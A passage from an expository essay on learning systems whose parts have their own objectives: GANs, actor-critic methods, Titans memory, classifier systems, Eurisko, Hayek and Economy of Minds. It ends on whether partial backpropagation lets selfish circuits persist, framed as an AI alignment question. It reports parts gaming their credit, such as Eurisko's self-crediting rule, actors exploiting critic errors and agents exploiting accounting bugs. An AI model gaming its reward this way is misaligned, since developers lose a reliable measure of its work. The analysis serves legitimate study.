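They also silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose, to check how well nutrient tracked a unit's worth. The rank correlation between nutrient and the rise in loss was 0.43 to 0.54 when new units inherited nothing and 0.30 to 0.42 when they inherited half. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures gave the same order of units. By the end of the experiment with five kinds of image, about 70% of the original units that had mattered most for the common images were gone.

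With full inheritance and plain gradient descent, 36% of the established units in the second layer and 42% in the third responded almost identically to another unit. These duplicates are close to a mild form of selfish part, since they persisted even though one unit could do the work of both. Duplicates also arise in ordinary training, and *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that continual backpropagation can separate them. When Jin and Li gave each new unit two parents, the share of duplicates fell to 9% or less, and accuracy rose slightly in three of eight settings and fell in none.

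*Bio-inspired Machine Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method with both death and replication, but it scores units differently. The paper notes that running the removal step straight after copying a neuron would delete one of the pair. Under its score, an exact duplicate is unnecessary, whereas nutrient depends only on how much the layer above uses each copy.

### Separate objectives and separate survival

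| Unit | Own measure of success? | Can it improve while the whole does worse? | Does it determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies? | Do copies resemble the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under Weight Maximization | Yes, growth of its outgoing weights | Yes, especially when they are large | Only whether its influence grows | No separate copies |
| Under continual backpropagation | Yes, its utility | Yes | Only whether it persists | No, its replacement is random |
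| In Jin and Li's networks | Yes, its nutrient | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it inherits weights |

Weight Maximization gives each unit its own objective, but the units still survive together because the network keeps every unit, however small its outgoing weights become. Units in continual backpropagation share an objective but differ in whether they survive, so they have independent fitness in the weaker sense that doesn't require copies. Jin and Li's units can have independent fitness in the full sense, although their weights still learn only from the common loss.

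An engineer could combine the two approaches by training units with Weight Maximization and regularly resetting those with the smallest outgoing weights. What a unit learned for its own reward would then also help it avoid being reset. In the example with the reward *z*² − *z*, the unit with a weight of 0.7 would learn to output 1 more often and its outgoing weight would grow, making a reset less likely even though its output lowered the network's reward. Weight decay would make such cases rarer by keeping the weights in the range where the unit's reward and the network's reward nearly agree.

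## Modules with different losses in one system

Chung tried to make each unit's reward agree with the network's. Some widely used systems are instead designed with modules that train on different losses, and in one of them the losses are exact opposites. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such systems, including synthetic gradients, as "games played by cooperating and competing modules". They give a mathematical way to measure how much of the interaction between modules a single loss could describe.

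### Splitting the Jacobian

An update rule that fails the symmetry test may still partly resemble descent on one loss. Any Jacobian J is the sum of exactly one symmetric matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and one antisymmetric matrix, (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose two players have one parameter each. The first player's update changes with the second's parameter at rate *p*, and the second's update changes with the first's parameter at rate *q*. The symmetric, or shared, part of their interaction is (*p* + *q*)/2, and the antisymmetric, or opposed, part is (*p* − *q*)/2. The table uses the two-weight network from earlier and one new game.

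| System | *p* | *q* | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, one loss | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Same network, *a* trained behind a stop-gradient | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| One player minimises *xy*, the other −*xy* | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the opposed part is zero, the players are in a potential game and descend a single function. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game with no symmetric part a Hamiltonian game, after the equations for physical systems that conserve energy, such as a frictionless pendulum.

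The game in the last row is the smallest example in Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), *Differentiable Game Mechanics*. One player adjusts *x* to minimise *xy*, so *x* changes at a rate of −*y*. The other adjusts *y* to minimise −*xy*, so *y* changes at a rate of *x*. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can improve alone. But *x*² + *y*² changes at a rate of 2*x*(−*y*) + 2*y*(*x*) = 0, so the two parameters circle the solution at a constant distance. Real training takes finite steps, which move the parameters away from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1.01, so after 100 steps the parameters have circled the solution about one and a half times and are 64% further from it.

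Neither loss shows how training is going, because both keep swinging between positive and negative. Letcher and colleagues point out the same problem in real systems, which have no single objective to measure progress by.

Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to correct the updates. In this game it adds −λ*x* to the update for *x* and −λ*y* to the update for *y*. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the distance to the solution by about 9%. The correction can change a player's parameter even when the change doesn't reduce that player's own loss. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, for example, the first player's loss is flat in *x*, but the correction still lowers *x*.

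The split describes how modules interact only near one setting of their parameters. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that a game is not in general the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, even though its Jacobian always splits. The two-weight network with a stop-gradient is an example. In a Hamiltonian game between two players with one parameter each, the opposed part must be the same everywhere, but in the network it is (2*ab* − *t*)/2, which changes with the weights.

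### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a system of two networks with opposed losses. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as images. The discriminator receives real and generated examples and estimates the probability D that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log D on real examples plus the average of log(1 − D) on generated ones, and the generator to lower the same sum.

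Suppose the real data consist of A and B in equal numbers, but the generator produces A 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives each kind of example a score equal to its share of the real data divided by the sum of its real and generated shares. That is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, for A and 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for B. The generator can do better by producing more B, so training moves it towards the real proportions. When it matches them, the best discriminator gives everything a score of 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the contested quantity, calculated with the best discriminator, reaches its minimum of about −1.39 only when the generated proportions match the real ones, compared with −1.18 in this example.

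Opposed losses can produce a result that engineers want. The discriminator's loss is lowest when the generator is poor, and the discriminator does no better than guessing when the system works perfectly.

The proof that training reaches this point assumes that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly and that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, but real networks satisfy neither condition. The losses are also not exact opposites in practice. If they were, a generated image that the discriminator scored at 0.01 would give the generator a gradient proportional to 0.01, too weak for it to learn much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D, which changes the factor to 0.99 and leaves the solution unchanged.

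*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) studies a generative adversarial network (GAN) with only two parameters, *g* and *d*. Every real example is the number 0, the generator always outputs *g*, and the discriminator's score is *d* times its input. Near the solution, this is the game of *xy* against −*xy* at half speed, so *g* and *d* circle the solution. When *g* reaches 0 the output is correct, but *d* is not 0 at that moment, so it pushes *g* past 0.

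A penalty on the slope of the discriminator's score shrinks *d*, so training moves towards the solution instead of circling it. But a popular method called WGAN-GP, which pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, does not converge on this example with a fixed learning rate and a fixed schedule of updates.

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested such penalties on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. When they penalised the slope only at real images, training diverged. When they penalised it at both real and generated images, training was stable, but an ordinary GAN produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. A generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just past the boundary that separates real from generated ones, even if it leaves out many kinds. Scoring each generated image relative to a real one prevented this, and the generator then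 produced all 1,000. With this loss and a more modern architecture, their GAN had a lower error than the established StyleGAN2 on images of faces (2.75 against 3.78 on a standard measure).

### Actors that exploit their critics

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. Many such systems contain an actor, which chooses an action in each situation, and a critic, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Training adjusts the critic to reduce its prediction error and the actor to raise the critic's estimate, so the actor learns from the reward only through the critic. The two losses differ but are not opposed, because the actor's objective would be the same as the system's if the critic were always right.

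Suppose an action of size *a* earns a reward of *a*, and the critic's estimate is *ca*, so the correct value of *c* is 1. Training raises *a* at a rate of *c* and changes *c* at a rate of −*a*²(*c* − 1). At *a* = 1, the split depends on the critic's error:

| Critic | *p* | *q* | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates, *c* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, *c* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
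| Overestimates, *c* = 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The opposed part is largest, and useful, when the critic overestimates. A higher estimate makes the actor choose larger actions, which give the critic larger errors to correct.

An uncorrected overestimate by the critic can make the actor worse. Suppose the true value of an action is 1 − *a*², but the critic's estimate is 1 − *a*² + 0.4*a*. The critic overestimates positive actions and underestimates negative ones, and its errors average zero. But training moves the actor from the best action, 0, to 0.2, where the critic's estimate is highest. The estimate rises from 1 to 1.04, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.96. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes this as the actor's actions exploiting the critic's errors.

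Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) prove in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, under some basic assumptions, following an imperfect critic leads to overestimates. These can grow because the critic learns partly from its own estimate of the actor's next action, so an overestimate spreads to earlier situations, and the actor then learns from the inflated values. In their tests on a simulated one-legged robot, the critic's estimates settled when the actor was fixed but could diverge when the actor learned from the current critic.

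Fujimoto and colleagues' method, TD3, trains two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates. An underestimate does less harm than an overestimate because the actor avoids the undervalued action, so the error doesn't spread. The table shows the average total reward on four simulated robots.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the lower-of-two rule |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
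| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

The rule made a large difference on three of the four.

Two critics are not enough to prevent overestimation when the system learns only from recorded data, because the actor never tries the actions that the critic overrates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured the gap between predicted and actual reward on three sets of recordings from the one-legged robot. The lower of two critics' estimates exceeded the actual reward by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. A critic penalized for high estimates on actions outside the data underestimated the reward by between 7 and 43.

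The damage also depends on how strongly the actor follows the critic. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the critic rates one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. If the actor weights each action by e raised to β times its rating, it chooses the overrated action 55% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 20. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a general bound on the actor's error that grows exponentially with β times the critic's error. A low β limits both the damage and how much the actor can learn from an accurate critic. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, with recorded data, one method reached the highest critic scores by choosing the actions least like the recorded ones, but did not perform well.

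Critics also fail for reasons other than exploitation. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) trained a system for up to 100,000 updates on only 1,000 recorded steps, and the critic's estimates diverged even for recorded actions. Keeping the actor close to those actions only reduced the divergence, but rescaling the critic's internal activations to a fixed length ended it. Critics can also underestimate values. According to *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), making the actor network smaller had this effect.

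### A simulated cancer treatment

Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, tested an actor and critic on a problem where they already had a good solution. The actor sets the daily dose of a drug for a simulated tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A cure means keeping the tumour below 5% of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days. The researchers hand-built a controller that waits until few resistant cells remain, gives the highest dose, and then holds a small, precise maintenance dose. An actor that learned to imitate this controller from 500 simulated treatments cured the tumour in all 30 test runs.

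They then continued training this actor with a critic. Within 1,000 updates the cure rate fell from 100% to 0% in all 15 runs, which covered five settings for how much the actor explores. TD3 failed in the same way, as did a version that penalised the actor for departing from the behaviour it had imitated. One such actor gave a low dose from the first day and kept the drug-sensitive cells at about 30% of the tumour's maximum size for the full 700 days.

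Dimitrov and Spigler followed the hand-built controller through a successful treatment and used the final critic to rate the failed actor's dose and the curative dose at each step. The critic rated the failed actor's dose higher in 96% of the states. The difference was largest in the maintenance phase, which needs the most precise dose.

This is weaker evidence of a faulty critic than it first seems, because a critic's estimate assumes that the current actor will choose every later action. The failed actor would not have completed the cure, so one curative dose followed by its usual low doses might really have earned less reward. Dimitrov and Spigler say their result is consistent with the critic causing the collapse but does not prove it. However, the speed of the collapse suggests that the critic was responsible. Only the actor had learned from the successful treatments, so the critic was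 probably still inaccurate when the actor began to follow it.

### Memory modules that learn during use

Most networks stop changing their weights when training ends, but *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes language models with a memory module that keeps learning as the model processes text. The rest of the model attends directly to recent text, while the memory, a small network, stores older material in its weights. For each token, the model produces a key and a value. The memory's local loss, which measures surprise, is the squared difference between that value and what the memory returns for the key.

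If M is the memory's weights, ℓ is the local loss and xₜ is the current token, the update is:

- Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)
- Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gate θₜ controls how strongly the memory responds to the current surprise, and ηₜ controls how much earlier surprise carries over. Both depend on the token. Another term makes old contents fade.

Suppose the memory is a single weight, which starts at 0, and a token has a key of 1 and a value of 2. The gradient of the local loss is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so with θ = 0.1 and no earlier surprise, the weight rises to 0.4. The local loss is lowest at a weight of 2, but suppose the model's final prediction is best at a weight of 1. Engineers train the rest of the model, including gates such as θ, on the error of the final prediction, and the gradient of that error passes through the memory's update. Training therefore moves θ to 0.25, which raises the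 weight to 1 and leaves a local loss of 1. If the token were irrelevant, training would move θ to 0 and the token would not change the memory.

The final or outer loss determines what the memory stores and how far it minimizes its own loss, unlike in greedy training. The parameters that training adjusts are all still optimized for one loss, because the memory's updates are part of the computation that produces the output, much like activations.

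The outer loss no longer applies when people use the model, but the memory keeps reducing its surprise, using gates tuned to the training data. A long string of random characters is surprising at every token, so in a model trained on ordinary prose it might overwrite something useful in the memory. The memory's loss could then fall while the model's predictions got worse.

Behrouz and colleagues report that their models outperformed Transformers with the same context window and scaled to more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce, because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. A successor, *ATLAS* (2025), measures surprise over a window of text instead of at the current token alone. The paper also notes that what such a memory learns typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is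 cleared.

*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to whole models. Each component can have its own gradient flow, and the optimisation problems can be nested or parallel. This difference affects shared objectives because an outer problem can tune the one nested inside it, as the final loss tunes the memory's gates, while two parallel problems have no such link unless a further loss tunes both.

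### Control over objectives and control over cells

Engineers limit conflict in these systems by changing what a module learns or how far its updates go, which brings the modules closer to a common objective. They penalise the discriminator's slope, take the lower of two critics' estimates, or train a memory's gates on the final loss.

The single-cell bottleneck ties together the survival of an animal's cells, and selection then favours controls on how often they divide. Engineers already decide how long the modules in a GAN last, so aligning the modules' losses has no effect on their survival. A cell that escapes control leaves more descendants, whereas a discriminator with too weak a penalty only makes training cycle or diverge.

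A memory's gates are the closest analogue to the controls on a cell. Selection among earlier animals shaped the signals that tell a liver cell when to divide, and the cell responds to them without measuring how many offspring the animal will have. Similarly, the outer loss shapes the gates before anyone uses the model. But a mutation can disable a cell's controls, and its daughter cells inherit the fault, whereas a memory's updates change its stored contents but not the weights that set its gates.

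| Module | Own measure of success? | Can it improve while the whole does worse? | Does it determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies? | Do copies resemble the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Yes | Yes, if the generator gets worse | No | No separate copies |
| Generator | Yes | Yes, by leaving out kinds of data | No | No separate copies |
| Actor | Yes, the critic's estimate | Yes, if the critic overestimates | No | Yes, in TD3 |
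| Critic | Yes, its prediction error | Yes, if the actor's results are poor but predictable | No | Yes, in TD3 |
| Memory module | Yes, its surprise loss | Yes, on unfamiliar text | No | No separate copies |

TD3 keeps a second version of the actor and of each critic, called target networks, to stabilize learning. Training periodically moves each target network a small fraction of the way towards the original, so the two stay similar. This copying has heredity but no differences in fitness, because its rate doesn't depend on the critic's error or the actor's score.

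The modules' losses also have little influence on what engineers keep after training. They usually discard the discriminator and the critic, however well these performed. If they train several systems, they can choose a generator by the quality of its images and an actor by the reward it earns. An actor that raised its score only by exploiting its critic would do badly in that comparison.

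## Modules that survive by the credit they earn

In some systems, a module's score helps it last and spread, unlike the higher score an actor got by exploiting its critic. The score is a balance that each module holds, such as a strength, a rating or a sum of money. Modules with low balances disappear, and those with high balances leave modified copies. Such modules can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, so the ways they can raise their balances matter a great deal.

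### Classifier systems

The computer scientist John Holland introduced classifier systems in 1976. A classifier system is a population of if-then rules, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". Each rule has a balance called its strength. When several rules fit the current situation, they bid for the chance to act, and stronger rules bid more. From time to time, a genetic algorithm picks strong rules, recombines and mutates them, and usually replaces weak rules with the new ones.

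Many useful actions bring no reward by themselves. Turning left may matter only because it leads to a corridor with food at the end. Holland's bucket brigade passes credit back to such actions:

1. The rules that act pay their bids into a "bucket".
2. The rules that acted one step earlier divide the bucket equally.
3. Any reward from the environment goes to the rules that are active when it arrives.

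If the last rule in a chain receives a reward, its strength rises, so it bids more the next time and the rule before it receives more. After enough repetitions, credit reaches the start of the chain, although each transfer is only between neighbouring rules.

The method's weak point is that several rules can be active when the reward arrives. According to *ZCS Redux*, Holland's 1985 description of the method shared the reward among them, but the better-known 1986 version did not. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that when the reward is shared, no rule clearly owns it, so a rule can gain just by being active when the reward arrives.

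Suppose ten rules share a reward of 100 and receive 10 each. An eleventh rule starts to act alongside them and reduces the reward to 66, so each rule now receives 6. If the newcomer bid 2, it gains 4 every time, while the other ten each receive 4 less than before. The newcomer is a selfish part in the full sense, because its strength grows and the genetic algorithm copies it even though it reduces the total reward.

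Giving every active rule the full 100 would be no better, because a harmful newcomer would not reduce the others' rewards and nothing would limit the number of free riders. Sharing limits their number because each extra copy reduces what the others receive.

In practice, classifier systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules going.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding them. Eurisko recorded the creator of each concept and rule, and its Worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It was used to design fleets of spaceships for a war game. The concept of energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulations showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in the United States in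 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules.

The rules could also modify and rate other rules. When Lenat first tried this, random changes to useful rules almost always produced useless ones, so success was rarely inherited. He then designed a new language in which a modified rule usually still made sense.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, explain that a rule's rating in Eurisko determined how much processing time it received, so the rules competed for survival and influence. One rule rose to the top of the scale by listing itself as a creator of other rules that turned out to be interesting, which earned it credit for their success although it had found nothing itself. When Eurisko ran for long periods, it repeatedly entered infinite loops.

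Lenat dealt with this by adjusting the rules by hand and protecting some of them from change. Miller and Drexler object that protection works only if it covers every rule that assigns ratings, which would leave a large part of the system unable to improve. Forbidding rules to reward themselves would not be enough either. If one rule regularly gave another a high rating, the second could gain by passing some of its resources back, which would increase the first rule's influence.

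They propose replacing ratings with a currency that no rule can create. With ratings, two useless rules can each add 50 points to the other's score in every round. If they pay each other 50 in currency instead, their total stays the same. If both start with 100 and also pay 1 per round for processing time, they run out of money after 100 rounds. A group of rules can then last only by earning from outside the group. The rules must not be able to change how the currency works, but their judgements of what is interesting can keep evolving.

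### The Hayek machine

Baum and Durdanovic built a system along these lines. They called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate although none of them has all the relevant knowledge. It consists of small computer programs, called agents, each with its own wealth. The system works as follows:

1. **Auction.** Each agent simulates what its program would do in the current situation and returns a number, which serves as its estimate of the value of the result. It bids that number or its whole wealth, whichever is lower.
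2. **Payment.** The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. **Action.** The winner's program acts. The winner collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid.
4. **Reproduction.** An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy the starting sum out of its own wealth and later receives about a tenth of the copy's profits.
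5. **Removal.** Agents pay a tiny tax on the computation they use. An agent whose wealth falls below the starting sum disappears, and any money it has left goes to its creator.

One of the system's tasks was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid until a marked car can leave. The table shows the payments in one solution with a reward of 13, ignoring taxes and payments to creators.

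| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

A1198 won two auctions in a row, so its second bid of 13.85 went to itself. It had bid slightly too much and lost money here, but it made a profit on other puzzles. The four profits add up to 6.25, which is the reward minus the first bid, because the other bids only move money between agents. The first bid leaves the system because there is no earlier winner to receive it.

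As in Weight Maximization, an agent's income depends on how much later parts of the system value its output. Here, though, that income also determines whether the agent survives and reproduces.

### Why harming the system should not pay

Baum and Durdanovic base the design on three conditions:

- **Everything has an owner.** The winner of an auction owns the whole situation. Only the owner can act on it, sell it or collect the reward.
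- **Trades are voluntary.** An owner can refuse to sell by bidding more than anyone else, which costs nothing because the payment goes back to the owner.
- **Money is conserved.** Whatever one agent pays in a trade, another receives.

They argue that if agents also accept only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total the system receives from outside.

Suppose agent B usually sells a situation to agent C for 9, and C finishes the task for a reward of 10. A newcomer, D, must outbid C, say with 9.5. If D's action raises the reward to 12, D gains 2.5 and the system gains 2, but if it lowers the reward to 4, D loses 5.5.

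D could still profit from doing damage if another agent, E, paid 10 for the spoiled situation. D would gain 0.5, but E would lose 6 each time and soon go broke. After that, D would have no buyer and would lose money as well.

D could also gain 0.5 by doing exactly what C does, without increasing the system's income, but only because C bid less than the situation was worth. If C had bid the full 10, a newcomer could have profited only by doing better. The argument holds strictly only once bids have risen to the true values, though D's entry does no harm in the meantime. Baum's condition for entry, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), is that a new agent must have greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

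A meiotic driver violates the condition that trades are voluntary, because it imposes costs on the other genes.

The argument depends on agents accepting only profitable trades, but Hayek's agents begin as random programs. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that agents making bad trades would go broke and leave better ones behind, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### Results and broken rules

Their main test was Blocks World, which has four stacks of coloured blocks, one of them a template. The system must copy the template onto another stack by moving one block at a time, and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward equal to the height of the template for a complete copy and nothing for a partial one.

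The best run solved almost 90% of problems with templates 200 blocks high and three colours. In each solution, hundreds of agents acted one after another, with a reward only at the end. The population's roughly 1,000 agents had specialised. A few cleared wrong blocks off the stack, most added correct blocks, and others declared the task finished.

These agents had an instruction that counts how many blocks already match the template. With the same instruction, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions solved problems with at most 8 blocks, on an easier version that did not require it to declare that it had finished. Without the instruction, the network managed 4 blocks and Hayek managed about 50. Planning programs, which search for a solution to one problem at a time, had solved a simpler version with 100 blocks in 11 minutes. Hayek took about a week to train but then solved new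 problems with 200 blocks in a few seconds.

It did less well on other tasks. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's Cube, but then progress stopped because each further improvement needed a longer piece of program than mutation was likely to produce. In Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all runs and at most nine in any one run.

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the system with its conditions broken.

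| Change | Condition broken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New agents receive money from outside | Conservation | Agents exploit the new money and stop cooperating on the task |
| Tax above 0.00001 per instruction | Conservation | The economy collapses to nearly random agents |
| A lottery picks the auction winner, with odds in proportion to bids | Ownership and voluntary trade | The system never solves more than 6 blocks |

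The lottery came from a simplified classifier system, and it makes doing nothing profitable. If the bids are 9 and 3, the lower bidder wins a quarter of the time. The lower bidder can then buy the situation for 3, leave it unchanged and often sell it for 9. The previous owner cannot prevent this by bidding more.

Programming errors had the same effect as gifts of money. Each time a bug let agents create money, the system quickly learned to exploit it. Baum and Durdanovic give few figures for these runs, so it is hard to tell how much damage a small violation does. But the failures are the kind their argument predicts, and the lottery runs failed even with the helpful counting instruction.

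### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents built from language models. All the agents in a population use one model, whose weights never change. They differ in their prompts, the written instructions that specify when each agent activates and what it does. Each agent also has a bid and some wealth.

At each step, the agents whose wake-up conditions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the task. Agents also pay a regular rent, and new agents replace those that run out of money. Each new agent has either a slightly altered copy of the richest agent's prompt or a corrected version of a failed agent's prompt.

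Unlike Hayek's agents, these agents do not estimate the value of each situation. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest competitor, so it is certain to act at least once. Its bid never changes. Qi and colleagues tried several other schemes, including letting the language model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked best.

Selection adjusts the bids instead. An agent that bids too much goes broke, while one that bids too little makes a profit and gets copied, and its copies bid slightly more. Qi and colleagues prove that if an action is worth 10 and newcomers raise bids by at most 0.5, the highest surviving bid ends up between 9.5 and 10. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that good newcomers keep appearing and that the value of each action stays the same. The last assumption is doubtful, because an action's value includes the next agent's bid, which changes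 as the population evolves.

Most of the agents could not do a whole task alone. In the mathematics test, each could write only a short passage, and in the finance test, each could use only one of four research tools.

| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one agent without the limits |
| Financial research, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one agent with all the tools |
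| Open-ended science, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best for agents that share experience |
| Cloud data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 for a program that evolves code |

On mathematics, the average run scored far above the untrained population's 15.9% but 8 points below a single unrestricted agent. Only the best run beat that agent. The finance and science tests had 20 questions each, so the best science result was four correct answers. Training clearly improved the population, but the evidence that the economy beats a single agent is therefore mixed.

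Removing parts of the system in the finance test suggests where the improvement comes from.

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Auctions added only 4.5 points on average, while copying rich agents added 19. Selection and inheritance among the agents seem to have mattered more than how they took turns.

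Inherited improvements also accumulated over several generations, which cannot happen with inactive units. In the science test, descendants of a single derivation agent took part in nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Over five generations, its prompt grew from four general instructions to eight, which included counting equations against unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original problem. Successful chains of agents often became shorter because separate checking agents had less to add.

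Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with access to every financial tool would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, but by the end only one such agent was left, while the number of specialists had grown.

### Gaps in the payment rules

Economy of Minds does not conserve money as strictly as Hayek does. In Hayek, a parent pays for its child's starting wealth, but the training procedure for Economy of Minds shows no such charge, so every birth adds money. Giving children free starting wealth destroyed cooperation in Hayek, but in Economy of Minds agents cannot create children at will, rent removes money, and the population has a maximum size. The procedure also limits the effect of newcomers that overbid. If an agent goes broke during a task, the system removes it, restores the others' earlier balances and repeats the task, so the others lose what it paid them in the failed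 attempt. They keep its payments from earlier tasks, however, so an agent whose successors are often overbidding newcomers could still earn more than its work is worth.

Agents could also work together against the rest. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a group cancel out, so the group disappears if it always loses money to outsiders. But a group that breaks even or better can persist, and might become a monopoly. Selection then acts on the group instead of its members.

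Such a group could hold the system back without breaking any payment rule, because voluntary trade protects agents from theft but also lets them refuse useful trades. Suppose an agent that carries out plans wakes up only for one planner's plans. A new planner may write better plans, but no agent acts on them, so it earns nothing and goes broke. An agent willing to carry out either planner's plans could earn more and end the arrangement, but only if one happens to appear.

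The system also has practical limits. Only the prompts evolve, so the agents cannot gain abilities that their shared model lacks. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the populations had 10 to 17 agents and that the researchers still plan to compare the system with single models given the same amount of computation.

### Whether fitness for parts does harm

| Part | Own measure of success? | Can it improve while the whole does worse? | Does it determine whether the part persists, grows or leaves copies? | Do copies resemble the original? |
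|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in a classifier system | Yes, its strength | Yes, by sharing rewards it did not help to earn | Yes | Yes, except after mutation or recombination |
| Rule in Eurisko | Yes, its rating | Yes, by crediting itself | Yes | Usually, in the new language |
| Agent in Hayek | Yes, its wealth | Only while other agents make bad trades | Yes | Yes, except after mutation |
| Agent in Economy of Minds | Yes, its wealth | Yes, through bad trades, new money or collusion | Yes | Yes, with small changes to the prompt |

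Each of the four kinds of part has its own fitness, but how independent that fitness is depends on the rules for assigning credit. Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the free riders in classifier systems resemble meiotic drivers, since they spread by taking credit that belongs to others. Hayek's conditions limit this among its agents, roughly as fair meiosis does among alleles. The agents do not survive or fail together. They go broke one at a time while the system continues, and these failures are part of how it learns.

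The payment rules tie an agent's fitness to the system's income, but that income may not reflect what engineers want. If the Blocks World reward had depended only on declaring the task finished, agents that declared it immediately would have prospered without breaking any of the three conditions. The system would then have been useless even though its agents' interests fully matched its own.

The conditions also hold only as long as the agents cannot alter them. Mutations can change the genes that control meiosis, but no Hayek agent can rewrite the auction. Cooperation in Hayek broke down when bugs let the agents get around the accounting. In Eurisko, the rules could write directly to the records that gave them credit. Huangyuan Su, one of the designers of Economy of Minds, is interested in future versions whose agents would judge which payment rules help and propose new ones. If agents could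 adopt such proposals themselves, a payment rule that favoured its proposers could spread as Eurisko's self-crediting rule did.

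## Does partial backpropagation favour selfish parts?

Rules in Eurisko and agents in Hayek could spread because their systems made modified copies of the successful ones. In *Genes did misalignment first*, the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore speculates that something like a selfish gene could also arise in an ordinary neural network. It would be a circuit, a group of connected units that do a job together, that persists because training does not rewrite it. Elmore predicts that such circuits will be more common where part of a model is shielded from updates, for instance because backpropagation doesn't reach all of it, and compares them to genes that cheat meiosis. Elmore treats a model that has its own goals and tries to protect them as a separate case, closer to cancer.

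The prediction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If it is right, engineers who use local losses to save memory or time also make it easier for a network to keep parts that the final loss can't correct. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Full backpropagation exposes every part of a network to the common loss.
2. Shielding a part removes that exposure.
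3. Parts that persist however well the network does can accumulate.
4. Parts that accumulate in this way can come to harm the network.

### What full backpropagation reaches

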